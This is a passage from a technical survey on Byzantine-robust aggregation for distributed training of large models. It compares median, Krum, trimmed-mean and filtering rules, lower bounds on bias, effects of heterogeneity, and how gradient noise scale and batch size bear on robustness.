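No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional example in which n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the workers that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest workers could instead be the f that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. Their mean is then f/(n − f) and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error of returning 0 by this variance gives f/(n − 2f).

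With ten Byzantine workers among 100, the minimum is 0.125, which means a bias of 35% of the typical honest distance. With one in a thousand, the bias is about 3%. This is larger than the 0.1% in the trillion-parameter example because the 3% is relative to the honest workers' typical distance from the mean, which is much less than Δ since nearly all of them agree.

Bareilles and colleagues define the smallest κ that works for a given rule as its robustness coefficient. They tighten the known limits for Krum and give the first ones for MultiKrum. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, add a form of clipping that comes close to the minimum. For ten Byzantine workers among 100, the published formulas give these ranges:

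| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 vectors | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Coordinate-wise and geometric median | 1 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

A simple example shows why the medians do badly. Suppose 45 honest workers send −1, another 45 send 1, and ten Byzantine workers also send 1. The honest mean is 0, but both medians return 1, an error equal to the standard deviation of the honest values. Allouah and colleagues reduce this problem with nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it before applying the rule. This lowers κ for the medians and Krum to the order of f/n, the best possible up to a constant factor.

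None of these values depends on d, but κ multiplies the total variance, so the bias can still grow with √d, as it does for Phocas. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the definition obscures this. The lower bound does not imply such growth, because its proof places all the disagreement in one direction, so the total variance equals the variance in the widest direction. When the noise is spread over many directions, a rule could therefore do much better without contradicting the bound.

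### When all workers draw from the same data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that homogeneous learning can be made secure, as long as the honest workers are in the majority and each has enough independent examples from the same distribution. Larger batches then bring the honest gradients closer together, leaving an attacker less room. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* proves that the gradient can become arbitrarily small in this setting.

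Momentum can do this without larger batches. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) have each worker send its momentum, a running average of its past gradients. At each step, the worker multiplies the old average by a number β slightly below 1 and adds 1 − β times the new gradient. With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 steps. The honest workers' momentums move closer together as training proceeds, and the method can reach any target accuracy for any f below n/2.

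Protection of this kind requires extra training steps. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) bounds the average squared gradient over T steps. When all workers draw from the same distribution, the bound's main term is proportional to the total noise times √((cε + 1/n)/T), where ε = f/n is the fraction of Byzantine workers and c is a constant that depends on the rule. Without Byzantine workers, cε is zero, so reaching the same bound with f of them takes about 1 + cf times as many steps. The total noise may grow with d, but this increases the number of steps by the same factor with or without Byzantine workers.

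If a data-centre operator shuffles one large dataset and divides it among the workers at random, every worker draws from the same distribution, however varied the people who wrote the text. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise treat training in a public cloud and volunteer computing as settings in which differences between workers' data can be overcome, because the server has the whole dataset. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider homogeneous data unrealistic for large models because users differ so much, but workers in a data centre are not users. In federated learning nobody can shuffle the data, so the differences between workers remain. Shuffling also sends malicious text to honest workers, which is a problem of data poisoning that comparing workers cannot solve.

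### The floor that heterogeneity leaves

When the honest workers' data differ, the server cannot tell whether a strange gradient comes from an attacker or from a worker with rare and valuable examples. Karimireddy and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound for every algorithm. Let G² be the largest average squared distance between the honest workers' noise-free gradients and their mean. The squared gradient can then remain on the order of εG², however long training lasts.

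A single limit G for all parameter values is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, note that it excludes even least-squares regression, in which the workers' gradients can move apart without limit as the parameters move away from the solution. They instead allow an average squared distance of up to

G² + B²‖g‖²,

where g is the honest workers' mean gradient. G now measures the disagreement that remains when the mean gradient is zero, and B measures the disagreement that grows with the gradient.

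With this model of heterogeneity, an honest majority is no longer enough. No algorithm can give a useful guarantee if the Byzantine share exceeds 1/(2 + B²), and below that share the squared gradient can still be as large as

(G²/4) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

For ten Byzantine workers among 100 and B = 0, this is G²/32, so the gradient may remain 0.18G long. If B² is 4, that length rises to 0.25G, and if B² is 8, ten Byzantine workers reach the breakdown point.

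Gaucher and colleagues show where such a floor comes from. With an (f, κ)-robust rule, the squared error of the aggregated gradient is at most κG² + κB²‖g‖². An attacker can stop progress once this error is as long as the gradient itself. Setting the two equal gives

‖g‖² = κG²/(1 − κB²).

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that this floor is tight up to a constant factor: for any κ, G and B with κB² < 1, there is a problem and an (f, κ)-robust rule for which training cannot get below it. Without momentum, random noise adds a similar term. Momentum removes that term but not the one from heterogeneity.

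They separated the two effects by training a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 17 workers and no attacker. When the workers had similar data but used only one example per batch, robust training without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, and adding momentum closed nearly all of the gap. When the workers had very different data and batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference. With four Byzantine workers, very different data and single-example batches, momentum helped against all three attacks, but robust training never fully matched averaging over the honest workers.

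Changing the optimizer does not remove the floor either. Muon, an optimizer used for large language models, adjusts the momentum of each weight matrix so that the update is about equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines Muon with robust aggregation, and its guarantee still contains a term for heterogeneity. In the paper's experiments under attack, which included a language model with 38 million parameters, the combination did better than the tested versions of stochastic gradient descent.

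Heterogeneity can do serious damage in small models too. Karimireddy and colleagues designed an attack called mimic, in which all the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker. The malicious users in the second case of the two-cluster proof do much the same. With 25 workers on MNIST, five of them Byzantine, the test accuracies were:

| Rule | Same distribution | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
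|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Centred clipping shortens each vector's distance from an estimated mean rather than from zero. In bucketing, the server averages random groups of vectors, here pairs, before applying the rule. Plain averaging did best when workers held different data because a few extra copies of one honest gradient hardly move an average. However, it would have no defence against a worker that sent a huge vector.

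### Larger models can lower the floor

More parameters may even help. If a model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data perfectly, all the honest gradients are zero at the same point, so G is zero and the floor disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach a gradient of zero despite Byzantine workers, provided B² is less than 1/(60cε). The honest gradients become more alike as training proceeds, which makes an attack easier to spot. Memorization, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat as a source of danger, helps the defender in this respect.

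No model can fit all honest users perfectly when they give different answers in the same context. If half complete the tennis sentence with "Federer" and half with "Williams", the best shared model gives each name a probability of one half. Each user's gradient still pushes the model toward that user's own answer. Adding parameters does not change this unless the context reveals who is writing.

Another option is to let part of the model differ between workers. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) analyses models in which the workers share the layers that process the input but each fits its own final layer. Once the final layers account for the differences between workers, the honest workers compute mostly similar updates to the shared layers. The remaining differences between these updates shrink with more rounds of communication and more data, instead of levelling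 off at a fixed size.

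## Rules without the square-root factor, and how many workers they need

The lower bounds allow a rule whose bias depends only on the variance in the widest direction. Statisticians had long known such a rule, the Tukey median, which picks a point that is central in every direction, but no known method computes it quickly in high dimension. Two groups independently found faster methods in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed the dimension from the error, while Lai, Rao and Vempala, in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, reduced √d to √log d. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) calls a rule weak if its bias bound grows with the dimension and strong if it does not.

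### A shift in the mean widens the spread

In high dimension, distance alone cannot identify an attacker. If the noise in each of 10,000 coordinates has standard deviation σ, honest vectors lie about 100σ from the true gradient, in different directions. Suppose a tenth of a million workers are Byzantine and all send the same vector, also 100σ from the true gradient. They move the average by 10σ, although none of their vectors is unusually far away.

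Along the direction of that shift, however, honest vectors vary by only about σ, so the Byzantine vectors raise the variance in this direction from about σ² to about 900σ². To add no more than σ², they would have to stay within about 3.3σ of the true gradient, which would move the average by only 0.33σ. This limit is the same for any number of parameters, provided there are enough workers to measure the variance accurately.

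In general, if a share ε of the vectors moves the average by δ in some direction, those vectors lie an average of δ/ε away in that direction, so they add about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. Byzantine vectors that point in random directions add little variance in any one direction, but the server can leave them in because their effects on the average mostly cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the task as detecting a "conspiracy" of outliers.

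### Filtering step by step

The best-known strong rule, iterative filtering, works as follows:

1. The server computes the average and the covariance matrix of the vectors that remain.
2. It finds the direction in which they spread most.
3. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, the server returns the average and stops.
4. Otherwise, it gives each vector a score, the squared distance from the average along that direction. It removes each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and goes back to step 1.

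Some honest vectors also lie far out in the chosen direction, so the server will remove a few of them. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane analyse, the server can remove only the share ε of vectors with the highest scores. They prove that while the variance is too large, honest vectors account for at most half of the total score, so on average each round removes at least as many Byzantine vectors as honest ones. Each round always removes the vector with the highest score, so the procedure ends after at most n rounds. On real datasets it usually takes only a few.

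The server can reduce vectors' weights instead of removing vectors at random. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) developed such a procedure in *Resilience*, and later work on distributed training adopted it. In each round, the server multiplies each vector's weight by 1 − s/s_max, where s is the vector's score and s_max is the highest score, and drops the vector when its weight falls to one half.

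Repeating the filtering matters because the attacker can set up decoys. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a few Byzantine vectors lie far out on opposite sides of the mean, so they create the direction of greatest spread without moving the average. The other Byzantine vectors shift the average in a different direction, which the filter finds in a later round, after it has removed the decoys.

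Lai and colleagues handle decoys differently, first discarding or shrinking extreme vectors to limit the total variance. The attacker then cannot inflate the variance in more than about half of the directions, so the plain average is accurate in the half with less variance. The algorithm keeps the average there and repeats these steps in the other half until one direction is left, where it takes the median. For a billion parameters, this requires about 30 halvings, and the remaining factor of √log d is about 4.6, compared with 32,000 for √d.

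Filtering needs a threshold that matches the honest spread, which the server may not know. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* lists this as a practical limitation, since an operator may first have to observe training without attacks to set the threshold. Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, from *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), needs no threshold. It averages the set of n − f vectors with the smallest spread in its widest direction. But with ten Byzantine workers among 100, a direct search has to compare 17 trillion subsets, the same number as for minimum-diameter averaging.

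### The guarantee and the stability condition

Suppose the variance of an honest vector is at most σ² in every direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, prove that filtering then has an error of order

σ√ε

with probability at least 9/10, if the number of vectors is of order (d/ε) log d. The quantity σ² here is the spectral norm of the covariance matrix. The dimension affects how many vectors the theorem needs, but not the error. The error is also the best possible up to a constant factor.

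If the noise has equal variance in all directions and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the error falls to order σε√log(1/ε). For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 0.15σ instead of 0.32σ. This result needs about d/ε² vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proofs rely on a property called stability. A set of honest vectors is (ε, δ)-stable if, after the removal of any share of up to ε of them, the following holds in every direction:

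- the mean of the rest is within σδ of the true mean;
- their variance around the true mean is between σ²(1 − δ²/ε) and σ²(1 + δ²/ε).

The condition covers every possible removal because the statisticians' attacker sees all the honest vectors and chooses which to replace. For example, he could replace those that lie furthest to one side.

When the honest vectors are stable, the server can use the variance of all the received vectors to check that their average is close to the true mean, without knowing which workers are Byzantine. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, under this condition, if the variance is at most σ²(1 + λ) in every direction, the average is within order σ(δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean. The server can therefore trust the average once the variance is small enough in every direction, even if some Byzantine vectors remain.

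For a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, d/ε is 10 billion, and the logarithmic factor raises the number of vectors required to about 200 billion. Each worker supplies one vector, and training uses tens to thousands of workers. In the experiments in *Being Robust*, the filter's error hardly grew with the dimension, but the tests went only to hundreds of dimensions.

### How the dimension returns when there are few workers

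With fewer workers, filtering still has a guarantee, but it depends on the actual spread of the honest vectors. Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, adapt a result by Steinhardt and colleagues that requires no minimum number of workers. If at most a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, the bias is of order √ε times the empirical standard deviation in the widest direction, calculated from the vectors that all n workers would have sent if they were honest.

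A small sample can make the widest direction look much wider than it really is. In a billion dimensions, the noise vectors of 100 workers are almost perpendicular to one another, and each has a length of about σ√d. Along the direction of one worker's noise, that worker alone therefore contributes (σ√d)²/n = σ²d/n to the variance. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, the largest observed variance is about

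σ²(1 + √(d/n))².

With n = 100 and d = 10⁹, the observed standard deviation in the widest direction is about 3,200σ, although the true value is σ in every direction. Multiplying by √0.1 gives a bias of roughly 1,000σ, ignoring constants. The attacker moves the median by 4,400σ in the same setting.

An attacker can shift the average by about 1,000σ when the filter's threshold equals the spread of the honest vectors. Suppose the ten Byzantine workers all send the same vector, 10,000σ from the true gradient. This moves the average of the 100 vectors by 1,000σ and adds about 9 million σ² to the variance in that direction. The honest noise has a variance of about 10 million σ² in its widest directions, so the attack stays below the threshold and the filter keeps the Byzantine vectors. They are also closer to the true gradient than the honest vectors, which lie 32,000σ away.

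Adding workers reduces this bias but not the median's. The table shows rough values for a billion parameters when a tenth of the workers are Byzantine.

| Workers (n) | Observed standard deviation in the widest direction | Bias of filtering, ignoring constants | Bias of the median | Sampling error of the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200σ | 1,000σ | 4,400σ | 3,300σ |
| 10,000 | 320σ | 100σ | 4,400σ | 330σ |
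| 10⁶ | 33σ | 10σ | 4,400σ | 33σ |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.3σ | 0.4σ | 4,400σ | 0.3σ |

When there are far fewer workers than parameters, the bias of filtering is about √ε times the sampling error of the honest average. Both grow with √d and shrink with √n. With 100 workers, the combined error is about 3,500σ, only 4% more than that of the honest average alone. The 4% figure understates the harm because the attacker can point the 1,000σ bias directly against the gradient. With σ = 0.001, the attack reverses the average step if the true gradient is shorter than about 1, compared with 4.4 for the median.

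The number of workers also limits how much better a strong rule can be. With 100 workers, the vectors can vary around their mean in at most 99 independent directions, so the widest direction carries at least 1/99 of the total variance. Because the bounds scale with the square root of the variance, one based on the widest direction can be at most about ten times lower than one of the same form based on the total, even for a model with a trillion parameters.

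This limit also applies to lasting differences between the workers' data. Gaucher and colleagues show that their analysis of training with inexact gradients covers rules whose error does not depend on dimension. Such a rule can lower the minimum error that these differences cause, but only if the differences spread over many directions.

### When the noise lies in a few directions

So far the noise has had the same variance in every direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, prove a bound that takes its shape into account. It uses the effective rank r, the trace of the covariance matrix Σ divided by its spectral norm ‖Σ‖, which is roughly the number of directions that carry the noise. If all directions are equally noisy, r equals d; if all the noise lies along one direction, r is 1. With a failure probability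 of τ, the error is of order

√(tr(Σ) log r / n) + √(ε‖Σ‖) + √(‖Σ‖ log(1/τ) / n).

The first term, apart from the logarithm, is the sampling error of an ordinary average. The second is the effect of the Byzantine workers, and the third accounts for unlucky samples. The number of parameters does not appear separately. The server can remove the factor log r by averaging random groups of vectors before filtering.

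Without that logarithm, the first term is no larger than the second once n reaches r/ε, so r/ε vectors are needed instead of d/ε. For ε = 0.1, an effective rank of 1,000 requires about 10,000 workers, and 100 workers are enough only if the effective rank is at most about ten. At these thresholds, the attack contributes as much to the bound as sampling error does. With fewer workers, the bound still applies, but most of it is sampling error.

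A low effective rank also makes strong rules less useful. For the same total variance, concentrating the noise in fewer directions increases the variance in the noisiest one and gives the attacker more room there. If an honest gradient again has a total variance of 10⁹σ² and 100 workers take part, replacing d by r in the earlier estimate gives a bias of about 1,000σ when the noise is spread evenly, 2,000σ when r = 100, and 11,000σ when r = 1. The worst-case bias of weak rules is of order √ε times the typical length of the noise, or about 10,000σ, so a strong rule offers no advantage at r = 1.

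Strong rules therefore gain most when the noise spreads over many directions and there are enough workers to estimate its shape. If both the effective rank and the number of workers are large, the gain is roughly the square root of the smaller of the two. Whether real gradients have a low effective rank has to be measured.

The failure probability τ also makes the theorem harder to apply to small groups of workers. The theorem requires ε plus log(1/τ)/n, up to constants, to be below some small constant. To keep the chance of failure over a run of 100,000 steps to at most 1%, it is enough to set τ = 10⁻⁷ at each step. With 100 workers, log(1/τ)/n is then 0.16, which is more than the Byzantine share. The proof may not cover such a run, although the filter might still work well.

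### Vectors in one step and examples in a whole run

In statistics, the number of vectors usually equals the number of data points, but in distributed training each vector averages many examples. A run of 100,000 steps with a million examples per step uses 10¹¹ examples, more than the 10¹⁰ that d/ε gives for a billion parameters. But with 100 workers, the server receives only 100 vectors per step. Even over the whole run it receives only 10 million, and the true gradient changes during training.

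The examples still help, because averaging them reduces the noise in each vector. Let s be the standard deviation of one example's gradient in each coordinate, and let b be the number of examples per worker, so that σ = s/√b. When n is much smaller than d, the bias of filtering is about

s√(εd/(nb)).

Here nb is the total batch, so the bias does not depend on how many workers share it. With a billion parameters and a million examples per step, the bias is about 10s for both 100 and 10,000 workers, whereas the median's bias rises from 44s to 440s between those two cases.

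This bias is small compared with the true gradient once the total batch is well above ε times the batch size at which noise and gradient have equal length. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, that threshold is a tenth of this batch size, ignoring constants. Krum's guarantee requires each worker to process a batch 431 times this size. The comparison is rough because Krum's figure includes a pessimistic constant and the filtering figure omits constants.

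Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, derive a similar dependence for training with random batches. They use the filter of Steinhardt and colleagues and allow up to a quarter of the workers to be Byzantine. Their squared error contains three terms: one for differences between the workers' data, one for ordinary noise, and one for the attack, of order

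σ²dε′/(nb).

Here, σ² bounds the noise of a single example's gradient, and ε′ is any constant larger than ε. Larger batches reduce the attack term at the same rate as they reduce the ordinary noise. If every worker uses all its data at each step, only the term for differences between workers remains.

Su and Xu study training in which each worker uses the same examples at every step. With N examples in total, their final error is of order

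√(f/N) + √(d/N).

In Chen and colleagues' bound, ten Byzantine workers multiply the fault-free error √(d/N) by about 3.2. In Su and Xu's result, ten such workers instead add a term that is 10,000 times smaller than √(d/N) for a model with a billion parameters.

The attack's effect still depends on the dimension d. Each worker averages N/n examples, so the formula for the observed spread gives a squared bias of order f/N + εd/N. The second term grows with d, but it is smaller than the squared sampling error, d/N, so it does not appear separately in the final rate.

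Su and Xu's theorem allows far fewer workers than parameters, and each worker may hold only a little data, but the total number of examples, N, must be at least of order d² times a logarithmic factor. For a billion parameters, d² is 10¹⁸. As in the work of Yin and colleagues, the proof has to cover all possible parameter values at once because the examples are reused. If the gradients have lighter tails, N of order d is enough. Su and Xu also assume that the expected loss is strongly convex, which is not true of most neural networks. They note in a footnote that "high-dimension" in their paper does not mean that d is much larger than N.

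### Tolerating a Byzantine majority with a few clean examples

All these rules need an honest majority, and some proofs allow at most a quarter of the workers to be Byzantine. A server can tolerate more Byzantine workers if it has a small clean dataset to combine with the many untrusted vectors, an approach called semi-verified estimation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, apply it to training with any number of attackers, as long as a known minimum share α of the workers is honest. Zhao and Wan (2023) described the method in an earlier paper with the same title.

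When most workers are Byzantine, they can form several groups that each look as plausible as the honest one. The server therefore filters the workers' vectors until only a few directions, fewer than some number p, still have a large variance. It uses the average gradient of the clean data in the p directions with the largest variance, and the average of the remaining untrusted vectors in the others.

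The advantage is that the clean data only has to provide an estimate in p directions instead of d. Using the clean data alone would give an error that grows with √d. The proof requires p to be greater than 8/α, so with 30% honest workers (α = 0.3), p is at least 27.

The attacker must not know the clean data. Zhao and Wan explain that an attacker who did could replace half of the honest vectors with their mirror images on the other side of the clean average. The server would then receive two groups at equal distances from that average and could not tell which was honest.

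The abstract by Liu and colleagues states that the method "gets rid of" the √d dependence. In Zhao and Wan's analysis, this requires the number of workers to be at least of order d/α, or more than three billion for a billion parameters and 30% honest workers. With fewer, the dimension returns through the filter's threshold, which even in the easier case, where the attacker controls a random subset of workers, must be larger than

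32σ²(1 + 2d/(αn)).

With 500 workers and a billion parameters, the error bound is about 100,000σ, three times the noise in a single honest gradient. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no satisfactory bound when d is much larger than the number of workers.

Their experiments nevertheless went somewhat beyond the range where the theory is useful. They used 500 workers, 350 of them Byzantine, and 50 clean examples. In linear regression with 100 or more parameters, two earlier methods that also use clean data failed to converge properly, while the new method still worked. The Byzantine workers in this test sent random noise, which is much easier to resist than a coordinated attack. The new method also reached the highest accuracy on MNIST with a network of about 25,000 parameters, or 50 per worker. A billion-parameter model with the same 500 workers would have two million per worker.

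## How noisy the gradients of large networks are

The √d argument assumes that gradient noise grows with model size while the length of the true gradient stays the same. The noise scale compares the noise with the true gradient, so measuring it in networks of different sizes tests this assumption.

### The batch size a robust rule needs

The noise scale is

B = tr(Σ)/‖g‖²,

where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples and g is the true gradient. In a batch of B examples, the noise and the true gradient have equal length.

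A worker that averages b examples sends a vector with total variance tr(Σ)/b, or B‖g‖²/b. Suppose a rule's squared bias is at most κ times this variance, as in the definition of (f, κ)-robustness. The bias then stays below a share θ of the gradient's length if

b ≥ κB/θ².

With θ = 0.5, the bias can cancel at most half of the true gradient, even if all of it points the wrong way.

In the Gaussian example with ten Byzantine workers among 100, the bias of the coordinate-wise median is 0.14 times the typical noise of one worker. Squaring gives κ = 0.02, so each worker needs a batch of about 0.08B, and the total batch is about 8B. This result holds even if the noise differs between coordinates, because the attacker shifts each median by 0.14 of that coordinate's standard deviation, and the combined shift is always 0.14 times the square root of the total variance.

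The table gives the batch per worker for θ = 0.5. The first column uses the attacks from the Gaussian example, and the second uses the proven upper limits on κ.

| Rule | Gaussian example | Guaranteed for any noise |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 0.05B | 20B |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.08B | 20B |
| Trimmed mean | 0.18B | 3.4B |
| Krum | 5B | 27B |

Krum's older variance-to-norm condition requires 431B per worker just to keep the bias shorter than the gradient, or 43,000B in total.

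The number of parameters does not appear in any of these figures, so a larger model needs a larger batch only if its B is larger. With the same Byzantine share, the median needs 0.08B per worker however many workers there are, so its total batch grows with the number of workers and reaches about 78B for 1,000 workers. Filtering needs only about 0.4B in total, ignoring constants, if the noise is spread evenly over many directions.

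### Where the noise scale comes from

Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the noise scale, B, in 2018 to predict how large a batch is worth using. They approximated the loss around the current parameters by a quadratic function and calculated the best step length for a noisy gradient. When the batch is far smaller than B, doubling the batch nearly doubles the best step length. When the batch size equals B, the best step is half as long as it would be without noise, and far above B a larger batch hardly helps.

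This calculation actually gives tr(HΣ)/(gᵀHg), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The simpler B equals this only if the loss curves equally in every direction, so *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats B as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate of the best batch size. For robust aggregation, the simpler formula is the right one because the bias and the gradient are compared by length.

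The critical batch size is the point beyond which larger batches start to waste data. In the 2018 model, the number of steps K and the amount of data D needed to reach a given loss satisfy

(K/K_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1,

where K_min and D_min are the smallest possible values. The critical batch size is D_min/K_min, at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that Jared Kaplan and colleagues used the same model in their 2020 work on scaling laws, which predict a language model's loss from its size and training.

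Measuring B takes almost no extra computation in data-parallel training. Suppose the squared lengths of eight workers' gradients average 11, while the squared length of their mean is 2.25. Averaging eight gradients divides the noise variance by eight but leaves the true gradient unchanged, so the squared length of the true gradient must be 1 and the noise variance of one worker's gradient must be 10. B is then ten times the batch size of one worker. A Byzantine worker could easily falsify this estimate, so an operator who wants to use it to set the batch size needs to measure B in a run without attacks.

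### The noise scale at different model sizes

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of B from 433 training runs. Of these, 178 trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. These models all had 12 layers and differed in width. The researchers scaled the initial weights and learning rates using maximal update parameterization, which lets settings tuned on a narrow network carry over to a wide one.

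At the same training loss, B was roughly equal for all five model sizes. It rose as the loss fell, and ended between 0.5 million and 1 million tokens in well-tuned runs. Larger models reached a higher B mainly because they reached lower losses, as McCandlish and colleagues had expected. The largest model had 45 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the noise per parameter and the length of the gradient had been the same in both models at the same loss, the largest model's B would have been 45 times as large, and the bias of the median 6.7 times as large relative to the gradient.

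The kind of task mattered far more. B reached tens of thousands of images for networks that classify pictures, but only hundreds for networks that generate them. Changing the learning rate by a factor of 8 or 16 also changed the measured B by nearly a factor of ten in one language model. Aach and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their largest model was about a thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model.

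*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It fits a formula for gradient variance to OLMo2 language models of several sizes, and finds that larger models have a higher minimum variance and that their variance grows faster with distance from the initial parameters. But these variances are absolute, not relative to the length of the true gradient, and they were measured at randomly perturbed parameters rather than at parameters reached by training. Total noise may well grow with the model, as the √d argument assumes, while B stays the same because the squared gradient grows too.

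### Separating model size from data size

More evidence comes from studies of the critical batch size, which researchers can find by comparing training runs with different batch sizes. This size is only an indirect guide to B, but it would be surprising if B grew in proportion to d while the critical batch size hardly changed.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which training takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. Larger models usually train on more data, so the researchers varied the two separately:

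- When the data grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew with the 0.47th power of the number of parameters.
- When every model trained on about 3 billion tokens, the exponent was only 0.087.
- When a 302-million-parameter model trained for different lengths of time, the critical batch size grew with the amount of data.

For an eightfold increase in parameters, from 151 million to 1.2 billion, the first exponent gives a factor of about 2.7 and the second a factor of 1.2. Making a model deeper had the same effect as making it wider.

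Zhang and colleagues explain the weak dependence on model size with a result about very wide networks. With suitable scaling of the initial weights and learning rates, training approaches a limit as the width increases, so further widening hardly changes the loss at each step or the best batch size. By contrast, they prove that in a simple regression model the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent between 0 and ½ when noise is the main source of error.

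In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested larger models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. They trained checkpoints from different stages of each model's training for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest one that did not noticeably increase the loss. In both models it started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens.

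The noise scale in these two models was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size, and in the 7B model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues conclude that B is an unreliable way to choose a batch size, partly because its derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, while language models are usually trained with the Adam optimizer. Aach and colleagues also found that B underestimates the critical batch size of language models, but by much less, and note that the two studies define the critical batch size differently. A low B is good for robust training. If B were a hundredth of 17 million tokens, the median in the 100-worker example would need a total batch of only 1.3 million tokens.

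Studies of the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, have found that it depends little on model size. Schaipp fitted a scaling law to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps, and found that the optimal batch size grows with the 0.57th power of the number of training tokens. His formula assumes that model size has no effect on the optimal batch size, so he also fitted a separate formula for each model size. The shared formula predicted held-out runs slightly better on this dataset but worse on a second one, so the assumption is plausible but not certain. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found no strong effect of model size in language models that generate text by gradually removing noise.

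In practice B will still be higher in larger models, because developers train them on more data and to lower losses. But the batch size that is efficient without Byzantine workers also increases. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law from Zhang and colleagues that puts the critical batch size at about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. The longer run has 152 times as much data and a batch about 11 times as large, so it still takes about 14 times as many steps.

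### Bias at the batch sizes in use

*LIBRA* (2026), a system for adjusting batch sizes during training, lists the batch-size schedules of several large models. Llama 3's batch size grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens, MiniMax-01's from 16 million to 128 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3's from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences.

The following table gives the bias as a multiple of the true gradient's length. It assumes that B is 1 million tokens, the upper end of the final values in *OpenGNS*, and that a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. The figures for the median assume Gaussian noise, and those for filtering assume evenly spread noise and omit constants.

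| Total batch (tokens) | Median, 100 workers | Median, 1,000 workers | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.4 | 4.4 | 0.32 |
| 4 million | 0.70 | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| 16 million | 0.35 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| 128 million | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

With 100 workers, keeping the median's bias below half the gradient takes 8 million tokens per step, which is within the range of Llama 3's batch sizes. With 1,000 workers it takes 78 million, which only the last stage of MiniMax-01's batch-size schedule exceeds. The number of workers is therefore a greater obstacle than the number of parameters. With 100 workers, Krum's variance-to-norm condition would require 43 billion tokens per step, so a run of 10 trillion tokens would have about 230 steps.

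These figures are rough because the studies above don't report B for these three models, and their B may be higher than that of a billion-parameter model. If it were 10 million tokens, every bias in the table would be about 3.2 times as large. Adam also rescales each coordinate by the recent size of its gradients, so the length of the bias before rescaling only roughly indicates how far an attacker can move the parameters.

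### Effective rank and rare words

B describes the total noise but not its shape. Aach and colleagues recorded the trace of the covariance and the squared length of the gradient at regular intervals, but not the spectral norm, so their data do not give the effective rank r. For weak rules such as the median this makes little difference, because their bias depends on the total variance. For filtering, the earlier estimate of the spread among n workers gives a total batch of about

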